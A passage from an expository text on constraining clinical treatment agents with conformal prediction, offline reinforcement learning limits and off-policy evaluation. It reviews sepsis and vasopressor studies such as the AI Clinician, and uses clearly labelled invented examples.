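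For each new case, conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the true label with a stated probability. The designer chooses what the label represents. If it is the action an expert would take, the set is a natural candidate for the permitted set. If it is the patient's diagnosis or outcome, the set has a different use and relates differently to expert error.

### A set built from 99 cases

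The standard version, split conformal prediction, needs a model that predicts how likely an expert is to take each action, and some *calibration cases* that the model was not trained on. Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases, each with the vasopressor dose a clinician chose, and accepts an error rate of 10%.

The hospital first scores each case for how unexpected the clinician's choice was. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that choice. A dose with a predicted probability of 84% scores 0.16, and one with 3% scores 0.97.

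Next, the hospital sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.93, as its threshold. For a new patient, the set contains every dose that scores 0.93 or less, meaning those with a predicted probability of at least 7%. If the model predicts the same proportions as in the five-dose example, the set contains three doses: none, low and medium. If the model gives one dose 97%, the set contains only that dose.

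The 90th score is the right threshold because of how the new patient's score (for the dose a clinician would choose) ranks among the other 99. If the new patient is no different in kind from the others, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which is exactly when it does not exceed the threshold. With n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With fewer than nine cases and a 10% error rate, that rank is higher than the number of scores, so the set must contain every action.

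The argument does not require the model to be accurate. A poor model still gives 90% coverage, but its sets are larger.

### What a 90% average leaves open

The ranking argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the 100 cases would have been equally likely to arrive in any other order. A treatment guideline introduced after the calibration cases would break this assumption, and so would a move to a hospital with sicker patients. An agent can also break it by treating patients differently than the clinicians did, so that later patients reach states that were rare in the calibration cases.

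Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over patients. Coverage could be 95% for the four-fifths of patients who are easy to treat and 70% for the rest, which still averages 90%. If the difficult fifth are the patients most likely to die, the average is a poor measure of safety. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage a particular hospital gets is typically about 3 percentage points above or below the target.

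Errors also accumulate over a course of treatment. If each of 18 four-hour steps has 90% coverage and the misses are independent, all 18 sets contain the clinician's choice for only about 15% of patients. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) gives a method whose guarantee covers a whole sequence of batches, even if the number of batches isn't fixed in advance. In a test on characters written by 50 people, with one batch per writer, the method reached 94% coverage against a target of 85%, but some sets listed all 62 possible characters. The method also needs new calibration cases for every batch.

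### Several experts for each case

When several experts judge the same case, dataset builders often keep only the majority label. In the five-dose example, this would leave only "none" and discard the opinions of half the clinicians.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues measured how calibrating on only the experts' top diagnosis affects coverage in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023). Several dermatologists had ranked the plausible diagnoses for each of 1,949 cases, out of 419 possible skin conditions. The researchers converted these rankings into each condition's share of the total weight, counting 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, and so on. When they calibrated on the top condition alone with a target of 73%, the prediction sets captured only 62% of the experts' weight on average. In one case, the set left out melanoma even though experts had listed it.

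Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, replaces the vote with random draws from the experts' shares. Ten draws for the patient in the five-dose example might give five of "none", three of "low" and two of "medium". Each draw gets its own score, so 99 cases with ten draws each yield 990 scores, and the threshold for a 10% error rate is roughly the 900th smallest. In the dermatology cases, this raised coverage to the 73% target and made the average set about 70% larger, from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

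With one draw per case, the usual guarantee of 1 − α holds. With more than one, the proven guarantee falls to 1 − 2α, or 80% when α is 10%, because ten scores from one patient are not equivalent to scores from ten patients. The proof uses p-values. In each round of draws, an action's p-value is the share of scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its own. The p-value of the action an expert would choose is 0.1 or less at most 10% of the time. The method averages each action's p-values over the rounds and excludes the action if the average is 0.1 or less.

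An average of p-values can be misleadingly low. For example, two p-values can each be spread evenly from 0 to 1 but linked so that whenever one is below 0.2, the other equals 0.2 minus the first. Their average is then exactly 0.1 a fifth of the time, so in this worst possible case the rule wrongly excludes the expert's choice 20% of the time instead of 10%. Stutz and colleagues observed average coverage close to 1 − α in their experiments, and using more draws made the result less dependent on chance. They also give a version with a guarantee just under 1 − α, but it requires setting aside some of the calibration cases.

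Gauthier and colleagues recover the full 1 − α guarantee by using *e-values*. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1, so it is 10 or more at most 10% of the time. Theirs is the new case's score divided by the average of all scores, including the new one. The method excludes an action if its e-value is 10 or more. Averages of e-values are also e-values, so averaging over many draws keeps the guarantee.

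However, the sets can become very loose. With 99 calibration cases, an e-value reaches 10 only if the action's score is at least 11 times the average calibration score. Suppose every case resembles the five-dose example, the model is accurate, and the score is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability. The method then permits any dose with a predicted probability above about 2 in a million, so all five doses stay in the set. With the same scores, the ranking method permits three. The e-value guarantee is therefore no help as a safety limit in this example, though a different score might do better.

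In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) predict the whole distribution of expert opinion. Their method produces a *credal region*, a set of probability distributions that contains the experts' pooled distribution with probability 1 − α. They then look for the smallest set of labels that has a probability of at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the region. This set contains the correct label with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − α), which is 90.25% if α and δ are both 5%.

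The region can distinguish two situations that look the same in an ordinary set. If it contains only distributions close to 50%, 28%, 16%, 5% and 1%, the experts disagree and the model predicts their disagreement well. If it also contains distributions in which nearly everybody gives the high dose, the model cannot reliably predict what experts would do. A cautious designer could permit only doses that at least 5% of experts choose under every distribution in the region, much like the pessimistic imitator of the previous section.

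Computation is an obstacle because the published algorithm checks every possible subset of labels. This is easy for the three classes in the main experiments, but the 25 treatments in the sepsis studies would require checking about 34 million subsets per patient.

These refinements do not change what the sets are guaranteed to cover. Stutz and colleagues state that their sets cover the labels experts would assign if they saw the case and their opinions were pooled in the same way. They consider this the best anyone can do when the true labels are never observed. Caprio and colleagues assume that the pooled opinion would approach the truth as the number of "faithful" annotators grew without limit. Experts who share an error are not faithful in this sense, however many there are.

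### High coverage keeps harmful actions in the set

A shared error therefore passes into the permitted set, and it is possible to calculate a minimum for how often this happens. Suppose experts choose a harmful action in 20% of cases, and the set contains the expert's choice in 90% of cases. Out of 100 cases, 20 have a harmful choice and 10 have a choice that the set misses. Even if all 10 misses fall among the 20 harmful choices, 10 harmful choices remain in the set. In general,

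share of cases in which the set contains the expert's harmful choice ≥ 20% + 90% − 100% = 10%.

This is the most favourable case. If misses are equally likely for harmful and harmless choices, the figure is 18%. If the experts share an error, the figure will probably be close to 20%, because the method leaves out unusual choices and the shared error is a common choice among them.

Raising the coverage makes this worse. At 99%, the set must contain the harmful choice in at least 19% of all cases. At 80%, the minimum drops to zero because every miss could then coincide with a harmful choice, though nothing in the method makes that happen.

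Coverage does not limit how much harm an agent can do. For example, a set that always contains every action has 100% coverage and restricts nothing. An agent's set may contain harmful actions that the expert did not choose in that case. An agent with good evidence about outcomes may still avoid them, but one with a bad reward could prefer them every time.

Coverage limits how often the prediction set omits the expert's action, but the set can still include harmful actions. Excluding those requires information about which actions cause harm, which conformal methods can use if somebody has recorded it.

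### Sets of possible outcomes

An alternative is to predict facts about the patient instead of the doctor's decision. The set then contains possible diagnoses, and the agent chooses a treatment that works acceptably for all of them. Under the usual rule, *max-min*, the agent finds each treatment's worst result over all the diagnoses in the set, then chooses the treatment whose worst result is best.

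In the following invented example, a patient has low blood pressure and the numbers score the result of each treatment from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | If the cause is fluid loss | If the cause is a weak heart | If the cause is widened blood vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large amount of fluid | 95 | 20 | 60 |
| Small amount of fluid | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| Vasopressor | 40 | 50 | 90 |

If the set contains fluid loss and a weak heart, the worst results of the three treatments are 20, 60 and 40. The agent therefore gives a small amount of fluid, which scores at least 60 if the true cause is in the set. If the set contains only fluid loss, the agent gives a large amount of fluid, which scores 95 if fluid loss is the true cause. More uncertainty thus makes the agent more cautious, whereas with a set of expert actions it gives the agent more freedom.

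If the set contains the true cause 90% of the time, then 90% of the time the result is at least as good as the agent counted on. Kiyani and colleagues (2025) proved that when an agent wants the highest guaranteed result subject to a fixed average error rate, the best policy is to choose the action with the best worst-case result (max-min) over a suitable prediction set. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) builds on this proof.

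The approach avoids errors in how doctors treat a condition, because the calculation doesn't use their treatment choices. It does depend on the scores in the table and on where the diagnoses come from. If the calibration cases are labeled with doctors' opinions about the cause, as in the dermatology data, the labels will contain any diagnostic error the doctors share.

An average failure rate can also hide a dangerous treatment. Suppose an agent recommends a drug to 900 patients and surgery to 100, and that 6% of the drug patients and 46% of the surgery patients have worse results than the agent counted on. That makes 54 failures with the drug and 46 with surgery, or 10% of all 1,000 patients. The agent therefore meets a 10% target even though nearly half of the surgeries fall short.

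Zhu and colleagues therefore require the error-rate guarantee to hold separately for each action the agent takes. This is difficult because the prediction sets determine which patients get surgery. If the designer enlarges the sets to make surgery safer, the agent operates on different patients, and the old calibration no longer applies. Their algorithm therefore gives each action its own threshold and adjusts all the thresholds together. In tests on two real-world datasets, error rates for individual actions were significantly lower than with earlier conformal methods, and average results remained competitive.

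This stronger guarantee can make the agent too cautious. Zhu and colleagues describe a specialised action that is excellent for a few easy cases and bad for all others, and a default that is fairly good for every case. An ideal policy would use the specialised action on exactly the easy cases. Their policy may use the default even for these, because it has to certify the specialised action for every case the max-min rule would assign to it, including borderline ones. The method also needs a finite list of actions, and any guarantee for a rarely chosen action rests on few cases.

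A further difficulty concerns *counterfactual* outcomes, which are what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive. In the table, the cause of the low blood pressure is the same whatever the doctor does, so a record of the true cause is enough to check every treatment. But survival depends on the treatment, and the records show each patient's survival only under the treatment given. Patients who received the high dose were probably sicker than the others, so they are not exchangeable with a new patient who might get it.

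Researchers can correct for this by weighting. If a certain kind of patient had a 5% chance of getting the high dose, each one who got it counts as 20 such patients. Zhu and colleagues mention work on the problem by Lei and Candès (2021), among others, but their own guarantee does not address it. The correction assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Researchers also can't make the correction for a treatment that no doctor gives, so an agent that relies on past outcomes still depends on the expert spread.

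### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues apply the conformal idea directly to harm. Their method needs a safe reference policy, a new policy optimised for reward, and records of what happened under the reference policy, including whether each action violated a safety constraint. The user sets the highest acceptable violation rate, and the method determines how far the agent may move from the reference policy towards the new one.

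As before, b(a) is the reference policy's probability of action a, but π(a) is now the optimised policy's. The method limits their likelihood ratio with a threshold β. The agent's probability of taking a is proportional to

the smaller of π(a) and β × b(a),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β reproduces the reference policy, and a large enough β reproduces the optimised one.

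The table applies this to the five-dose example, with an invented optimised policy that favours the high dose. Suppose the constraint is that the drug must not cause a dangerous heart rhythm, which occurs in 4% of patients on each of the three lowest options, 20% on the high dose and 50% on the very high dose.

| | Clinicians | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 24% | 19% | 17% | 10% |
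| Low | 28% | 24% | 19% | 17% | 10% |
| Medium | 16% | 38% | 38% | 34% | 20% |
| High | 5% | 12% | 19% | 26% | 50% |
| Very high | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Violation rate | 5.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 10.5% | 16.6% |

Because of the rescaling, the agent can give a dose more than β times as often as the clinicians do. With β = 2, it gives the high dose about 3.8 times as often.

The designer can estimate the last row from the clinicians' records, without trying these policies on patients, because the designer knows exactly how often each policy would choose each dose. With β = 2, each record of a high dose gets a weight of about 3.8, and each record of no vasopressor gets a weight of about 0.4. The weighted share of violations estimates the new policy's violation rate.

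Prinster and colleagues start from the most cautious β and increase it, stopping at the first value whose estimated violation rate exceeds the limit, even if a bolder value would have passed. Estimating the rate for every β and picking the boldest that looks safe would be biased, because it favours values whose violations are rare in the records by luck.

They also add a margin by treating the next patient as a certain violation and giving that patient the largest weight any action could have. Suppose the limit is 10% and the recorded violation rates match the true ones. With 500 records, the estimate for β = 2 rises from 8.8% to about 9.5%, so the agent may use β = 2. With 100 records, the estimate rises to about 12%, and the agent has to stay at β = 1. More records therefore give the agent more freedom, which they would not do under a fixed ratio or KL budget.

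The resulting guarantee is slightly weaker than the declared limit. For a 10% limit, the expected violation rate is at most 10% plus 0.9 times the average proportional change in β when one calibration record replaces another. If that change is 1%, the guarantee is 10.9%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute in practice, so the researchers approximate them.

The agent can choose an action by *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability β × b(a)/π(a), or always if that figure is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 2, it accepts a proposed high dose one time in five and a proposed low dose every time. This produces the frequencies in the table without the need to calculate them, which is useful when the possible actions, such as long texts or protein sequences, are too numerous to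 list. Users can also change the violation limit without retraining either policy.

Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. One tests the underlying statistical method on answers to medical questions, rather than testing the control of a policy. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 4,850 questions, and another model split the answers into separate claims. The method then removed low-confidence claims, aiming to keep the share of false claims among the rest below a limit. It met every limit from 0.5% to 10%, and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often far more. It thus controlled what a set wrongly contains, which ordinary coverage does not do. But a language model judged which claims were false by comparing them with reference answers, some of which were also written by a language model.

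In another experiment, a program chose which records to learn from next in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. It started with 48 records and added 10 more, with a violation limit of 20%. The datasets had no safety constraints, so the researchers invented one that made unusual records more likely to be violations. The method kept violations within the limit in all three, and in some cases the program made more accurate predictions than it did without control.

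The hardest test imitated protein design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols and learned from their scores over 20 rounds, while hidden rules made some sequences infeasible. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible, but with control the rate followed the declared limit. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% failure rate is tolerable in generating candidate molecules on a computer, but not in treating patients. A test on a two-dimensional mathematical problem, with a limit of 40%, gave similar results.

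In all of these tasks, a program could check for violations immediately. The decisions were either separate or made in rounds where the change in the program's own behaviour was known. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of situations the agent faces stays the same. A treatment policy changes the patient's next state, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to a hospital stay with 18 decisions. The guarantee is also an average over situations, and Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular case.

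The method depends most on the safety of the reference policy. Suppose the limit is 10%, but clinicians cause violations in 20% of cases. With enough records, even the most cautious β fails the test. The method then falls back on the reference policy, and the violation rate stays at 20%. The user can see that the test has failed, but the method has no safer policy to return. Prinster and colleagues contrast the method with *Seldonian* algorithms, which return a policy only if there is strong evidence that it meets the constraint. In a hospital, returning no policy would leave the decisions to the same clinicians.

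The user could instead raise the limit to 25%. The guarantee would then be valid, but it would let the agent cause more violations than the clinicians do.

A harm that nobody records as a violation is more dangerous, because the test can still pass. If clinicians wrongly withhold vasopressors and the only recorded violation is a dangerous heart rhythm, their policy will look safe in the records. With β = 2 in the example, the ratio bound still limits the unrecorded harm to about 3.8 times the clinicians' level, but the declared 10% limit does not apply to it.

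## Tests in simulation and on past patient records

In a simulator, researchers can let an agent act, see whether its unusual choices work, and measure what it gains or loses from a limit. With patient records, they have to estimate that effect, because the records show only what followed the treatments that clinicians gave.

### Agreement in some places, disagreement in others

*Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses driving to explain why a uniform penalty for departing from recorded behaviour can fail. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in very different ways, some of them dangerous. A strong penalty makes the agent copy the dangerous merging, while a weak one may let it run the light.

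The researchers demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. The recorded behaviour always headed for the goal in the hallways but moved away from it about 80% of the time in the rooms. The researchers tried two standard methods that penalise an agent for straying from the recorded distribution of actions. Both agents got stuck in the rooms at the best settings the researchers could find, and hit the hallway walls when the penalty was weaker.

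One of the two methods, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers its estimate of an action's value by an amount proportional to

(agent's probability of the action / recorded probability) − 1.

If the right move makes up 5% of the recorded moves in a room, an agent that always makes it has a ratio of 20, so the penalty is 19 units. For an agent that always makes the wrong move, which makes up 80% of the recorded moves, the penalty is only 0.25 units. The rooms thus resemble cases where most experts make the same error and a minority avoids it. The right move is in the records and earns more reward, but the penalty can outweigh the reward.

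ReDS, the remedy proposed by Singh and colleagues, trains a second policy to find actions that are common in the records but seem to lead to poor results. It then lowers the estimated values of those actions, which cancels much of the advantage that CQL gives them for being common. Actions that never appear in the records still get a heavy penalty. The result is roughly a support constraint, under which the agent may concentrate on a rare good action but may not choose one that is absent from the records. In the maze, the ReDS agent reached the goal 80% of the time.

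The researchers then built harder tests, in which the recorded behaviour varied much more in some situations than in others. The table shows scores in larger mazes and success rates (in percent) on robot-arm tasks.

| Test | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, uneven randomness | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, uneven route preferences | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, uneven randomness | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, uneven route preferences | 50 | 45 |
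| Placing an object in a tray | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Sorting objects, easier version | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Sorting objects, harder version | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS helped most where the variability was most uneven, and plain CQL scored highest in one of the mazes. Two older methods that also use support constraints scored zero in all four mazes, so permitting the right set of actions is not enough if the learning method cannot find the good ones. Training produces many versions of an agent, and for every method Singh and colleagues picked the best version by running it in the simulator, an advantage that no hospital has.

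### The AI Clinician and its filter

The AI Clinician (2018) learned from intensive-care records how to treat sepsis. It sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Its reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

Komorowski and colleagues wanted to reduce the "huge variability in practice" by narrowing clinicians' many choices to a more rational set. They wrote that their limit on rare decisions kept the system from suggesting any "nearly never taken in real life". They stressed that it was a proof of concept and not ready for patients.

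*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the system from its published code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The code's filter removed an action from a state if clinicians had taken it there fewer than five times. The filter still let through some very rare choices. In 15 states, the recommended treatment made up at most 1% of clinicians' actions.

One of these states contained patients whose measurements were mostly normal. Clinicians most often gave them 30 ml of fluid, about enough to keep a drip line open, and no vasopressor. The system recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor, a treatment clinicians had chosen 6 times out of 632.

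Ji and colleagues then read the medical notes of a patient who had been in this state. She was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors had already reduced or stopped both treatments. An X-ray had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, so giving her the recommended fluid would probably have increased her risk. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

The researchers also examined the 100 states in which clinicians had least often used the treatment the system recommended. On average, clinicians chose that treatment 1.5% of the time, or 6.4 times per state, and chose the most common treatment 35.7% of the time. In 99 of these states, the most common treatment included no vasopressor. The system recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them, and in 49 it recommended a large dose.

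The policy is at its most unusual in these 100 states, but they account for 26.2% of the recorded treatment steps. The finding is also compatible with Komorowski and colleagues' figures, since the recommended action could be much rarer than 5% in the 237 states where its frequency was 5% or lower.

A fixed count is a poor way to exclude rare actions because it represents a smaller share of decisions as the database grows. Five uses are 5% of 100 decisions but 0.8% of 632. A minimum share of 5% would have required 32 uses in the surgical patient's state and excluded the recommended treatment.

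### Why the rare treatments looked good

All 6 patients who got the rare treatment in that state survived. Of the 161 who got the common one, 148 survived. The system compared the two survival rates, 100% and 92%, without accounting for how few patients the first came from.

If the rare treatment's true survival rate were also 92%, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The system also searched through many treatments for the best record. If five rare treatments each had a true survival rate of 92% and were used six times, the chance that at least one had a perfect record would be about 99%. A filter that requires only five uses therefore makes the agent likely to choose treatments whose good results are due to luck.

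*Confounding* is a separate problem that larger samples do not fix. It occurs when something the analysis leaves out affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose one state contains 800 mildly ill patients, of whom 95% survive, and 200 severely ill patients, of whom 50% survive. A drug makes no difference to either group, but doctors can tell the groups apart and give it to 160 of the severe patients and 40 of the mild ones. The recorded survival rate will be 59% with the drug and 93% without it. A program that cannot distinguish the two groups will wrongly estimate that the drug sharply lowers survival.

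Confounding can also make aggressive treatment look good. For example, patients who need a vasopressor briefly after planned surgery may recover better than other patients with the same measurements. Ji and colleagues noted that the system lacked information about surgery and some underlying diseases, but they did not show that this kind of confounding occurred in their case. Another patient they reviewed died of lung disease caused by cancer and pneumonia. The system predicted survival in all five of its simulations of his treatment, although it could only adjust fluids and vasopressors.

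The data preparation also introduced an error. The code cut each record off after 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual outcome to the last one, so a patient who was still in intensive care at step 20 and later recovered appeared to leave at step 20. Because the system's model of patients did not track how much time had passed, it could predict these sudden endings at any point in the stay.

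As a result, the model predicted that patients would recover and be discharged while still receiving strong treatment. Among the recorded stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% ended with the patient on a vasopressor. The figure was 52.8% among the stays the model simulated under the learned policy.

Komorowski and colleagues checked their model and found that average stays matched closely, at 14.51 steps in simulation and 14.42 in the data. Ji and colleagues later found that similar averages could hide different distributions. Real stays clustered around a typical length, but the simulations produced far too many very short stays.

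None of these errors took the system outside its permitted set. The filter limited the available treatments, but the system used faulty estimates to choose among them.

### How researchers score a policy that nobody has used

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data produced by one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. The most common method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. It uses the same kind of probability ratio as conformal policy control, multiplied over every step of the stay.

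Few patients' records may be useful for evaluating the new policy, even when clinicians take each of its actions some of the time and the records omit nothing important. Suppose a policy recommends one specific action at each step, and clinicians take that action 80% of the time. Over 18 steps, only 1.8% of patients will have received the recommended treatment throughout, or about 270 in a database of 15,000. If clinicians take the recommended action 50% of the time, the expected number is below one. Researchers therefore report an *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate.

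The patients who count towards a policy's score may also be unusually healthy. In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored better than the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method had discarded every patient who received either drug, so it had scored this policy on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit from the same bias, because it gave more vasopressor than clinicians did.

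That reply explains the odd result, but the bias is still possible when a policy gives more drugs. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) showed that a policy can raise its score by choosing treatments that patients with poor outcomes did not receive. In the earlier example of 800 mild and 200 severe patients, the true survival rate is 86% under any treatment. Suppose the records now distinguish the two groups. If a policy recommends a treatment for the severe patients that none of them received, all 200 get a weight of zero. The policy then scores 95%, the survival rate of the mild patients.

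Testing the policy on a separate group of patients may not expose the problem, because the same kinds of patients can drop out again. A program that searches for the highest score will tend to find policies with this problem.

Liu and colleagues proposed a limit called *eligible actions*, under which the agent may take an action only if at least one sufficiently similar patient in the records received it. This is close to the full-range rule from the five-dose example, but uses recorded patients instead of a panel. It differs from requiring a minimum predicted probability, because a model of clinicians' behaviour can give a sizeable probability to an action that no similar patient received.

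The limit was tested in a simulator of brain tumours, where the agent decided each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. Random treatment scores 0, and the best policy a program found by experimenting in the simulator scores 100. The table compares the true scores with the average scores estimated from records.

| Method | Estimated from records | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 95 | 96 |
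| Minimum probability under recorded behaviour | 93 | 77 |
| No limit on actions | 93 | 77 |
| BCQ | 94 | 14 |
| PQL, a more pessimistic relative of BCQ | 94 | 20 |

Judged from the records, all five methods looked almost equally good, although two of them performed about as well as random treatment. BCQ and PQL assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, which was not true in this simulator. When the researchers changed the simulator to satisfy this assumption, PQL scored 100, eligible actions 90 and BCQ 83. The recorded behaviour gave every action at least a 15% chance, so the minimum-probability limit could exclude very little and did no better than no limit.

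Liu and colleagues also applied the methods to the records of 14,971 sepsis patients. The policy limited to eligible actions had an estimated score of 92.3, with a 95% interval of 90.9 to 95.8, while the clinicians scored 81.1. A policy using a minimum-probability limit scored 90.2, so the advantage over that method was uncertain. The test group contained 2,995 patients, but the effective sample size for the best policy was 437. No simulator was available to check these estimates, and the tumour results show that such estimates can be very wrong.

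### Departing from clinicians only with evidence

The simplest protection against lucky results is to demand stronger evidence before departing from common practice. Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020) built this into the learning process in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*. Their program generates many models of how patients respond to treatment, all plausible given the data, and departs from the clinicians' most common action only if the alternative is better in nearly all of them. The user sets the acceptable probability that the alternative is no better, such as 5%.

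A simplified version of this test would have rejected the treatment that the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended for the surgical patient. All 6 patients who received that rare treatment survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the common one. If all survival rates are considered equally likely beforehand, these counts leave a 54% probability that the rare treatment is no better than the common one.

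As with a KL budget, the agent gets more freedom where experts disagree, but here it does so because disagreement produces data about several actions.

Sonabend-W and colleagues tested the method on 12,991 courses of sepsis treatment, with a reward based on a score of organ failure. The program hardly departed from the clinicians' decisions at thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10%. Several methods that departed more had much worse estimated results. The researchers concluded that the data did not contain enough information to improve on the clinicians.

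This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the large gains that other studies estimated from the same public database, MIMIC-III. Most of those studies used a different reward, survival, which may explain part of the gap. But the method with the strictest evidence requirement supported almost no changes, which is a reason to doubt the larger gains.

In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a program to advise on low blood pressure in intensive care that gave no advice where clinicians agreed. They sorted treatments into four classes (nothing, fluid, a vasopressor, or both) and defined a *decision point* as a moment when clinicians had chosen each of at least two classes in 20 or more very similar cases. The program learned from 11,739 intensive-care stays and grouped the decision points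 into 33 clusters, few enough for doctors to review the advice for each one.

The learned policies scored −0.93 or −0.94, depending on the reward used in training, and the clinicians scored −1.11 (higher is better). The effective sample size was about 1,900 out of 3,884, much larger than in the sepsis study by Liu and colleagues, partly because the policies stayed close to what clinicians did.

With this design, the program finds no decision point, and so gives no advice, where nearly all clinicians make the same error. It can also count doctors' responses to unrecorded details as real disagreement.

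### Offering several actions that seem equally good

An agent can also leave the final choice to a clinician. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) designed a program that recommends a set of treatments with similar expected results. The clinician can then choose among them based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

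The program includes an action only if the expected result stays within 5% of the best possible, assuming the clinician will choose the worst action from each later set. If it instead listed every action within 5% of the best at each step, small losses could compound. A clinician who lost 5% of the remaining value at each of 18 steps would keep only about 40% of the original value.

Tang and colleagues applied this method to 20,940 sepsis patients, again excluding actions used fewer than five times in a state. With a margin of 5%, the method recommended more than one action in half the states. Healthier patients had more options on average, perhaps because the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable.

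On a scale from −100 (every patient dies) to 100 (every patient survives), the clinicians scored 73.1. The recommended sets scored 84.3 under one evaluation method and 89.7 under another, compared with about 92 for a policy that always gave the single best action. Offering a choice therefore lowered the estimated score by between 2 and 7 points, depending on the method.

Unlike the expert spread, these sets group treatments whose recorded outcomes look similar, even if doctors choose one much more often than the other. But that similarity can be misleading. The program sometimes rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to doing nothing. Tang and colleagues suggested that some patients were so ill that neither approach would change the outcome. Confounding could produce the same pattern if doctors gave the high doses to patients who would otherwise have done even worse. A clinician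 would notice that very high doses and no treatment are strange alternatives, but an agent acting alone could choose either.

### Limiting the states that patients reach

An agent can choose a common action at every step and still bring a patient into a condition that hardly appears in the records. Its estimates are then unreliable whichever action it takes next. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a "guardian", which draws a boundary around the combinations of patient condition and dose found in the records and limits how often a policy is expected to cross it during treatment.

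Two added limits, a minimum blood oxygen level of 92% and a minimum urine output, came from medical guidelines. They do not depend on what clinicians usually did, so they could in principle detect a harmful habit in the records, but only if the harm affects blood oxygen or urine output.

The researchers tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays. Two methods that plan with a learned model of patients almost never matched the clinicians' decisions without the guardian, but matched them more than half the time with it. The version with both the guardian and the medical limits had an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for standard care.

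That would be a 78% reduction in deaths, but the figures are estimates from past records, and no patient received the treatment. The baseline is also puzzling because it differs from the 13.8% in-hospital death rate in the sepsis group that Tang and colleagues drew from the same database. The two groups were not identical, but the difference suggests that Yan and colleagues' figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting deaths.

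The guardian did not improve every result. When the researchers added it to two versions of CQL, agreement with clinicians rose or stayed the same, but estimated mortality increased from 4.86% to 5.53% for one version and from 4.81% to 5.17% for the other. The guardian may have blocked useful treatments, or the lower figures may have come from unreliable estimates outside the boundary. It is not possible to tell which from the records alone.

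### Why records cannot test an action that nobody took

Two hospitals could have identical records in which doctors never give a certain drug to patients with sepsis, even though the drug would save every patient who now dies at one hospital and kill every sepsis patient at the other. No calculation based on those records alone can tell the two hospitals apart.

Importance sampling visibly fails in this case because it would have to divide by a probability of zero. Methods that predict outcomes with a model of the patient can still produce an estimate, but it comes from the model's assumptions about how the drug resembles treatments that doctors did use. In the first hospital, a study might report that the best policy limited to treatments the doctors used saves 5% more patients than the doctors do. That result could be correct even though the unused drug would save every patient.

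The same limit affects the choice of cut-off. If a designer raises the minimum from five uses to 50 and the estimated survival rate falls, the removed actions may have been good, or they may have had a few lucky results. More records can help show which explanation is right if the actions remain in use and confounding is under control, but they cannot help with an action that is never used.

Sonabend-W and colleagues' program followed the doctors when the records gave too little support for an alternative. It would do this whether the doctors were correct or had all made the same mistake and left no examples of anything better. A failure to beat the doctors is therefore weak evidence that they were right.

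## How guidelines, expert panels and courts turn differing opinion into permission

Patient records show what clinicians did, but not whether other clinicians would have approved. Professions had to settle that question long before AI. Guideline writers recommend treatments, expert panels rate them, ethics committees decide when doctors may assign them at random, and courts decide when a choice was negligent. A designer could build a permitted set from the rules any of these groups use, but those rules differ, in conflicting ways, on what disagreement between experts should mean.

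### A ventilator guideline as a hard limit

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Clinicians set the volume of each breath, the share of oxygen in the air, and the pressure that remains in the lungs between breaths. Large breaths can overstretch and injure the lungs.

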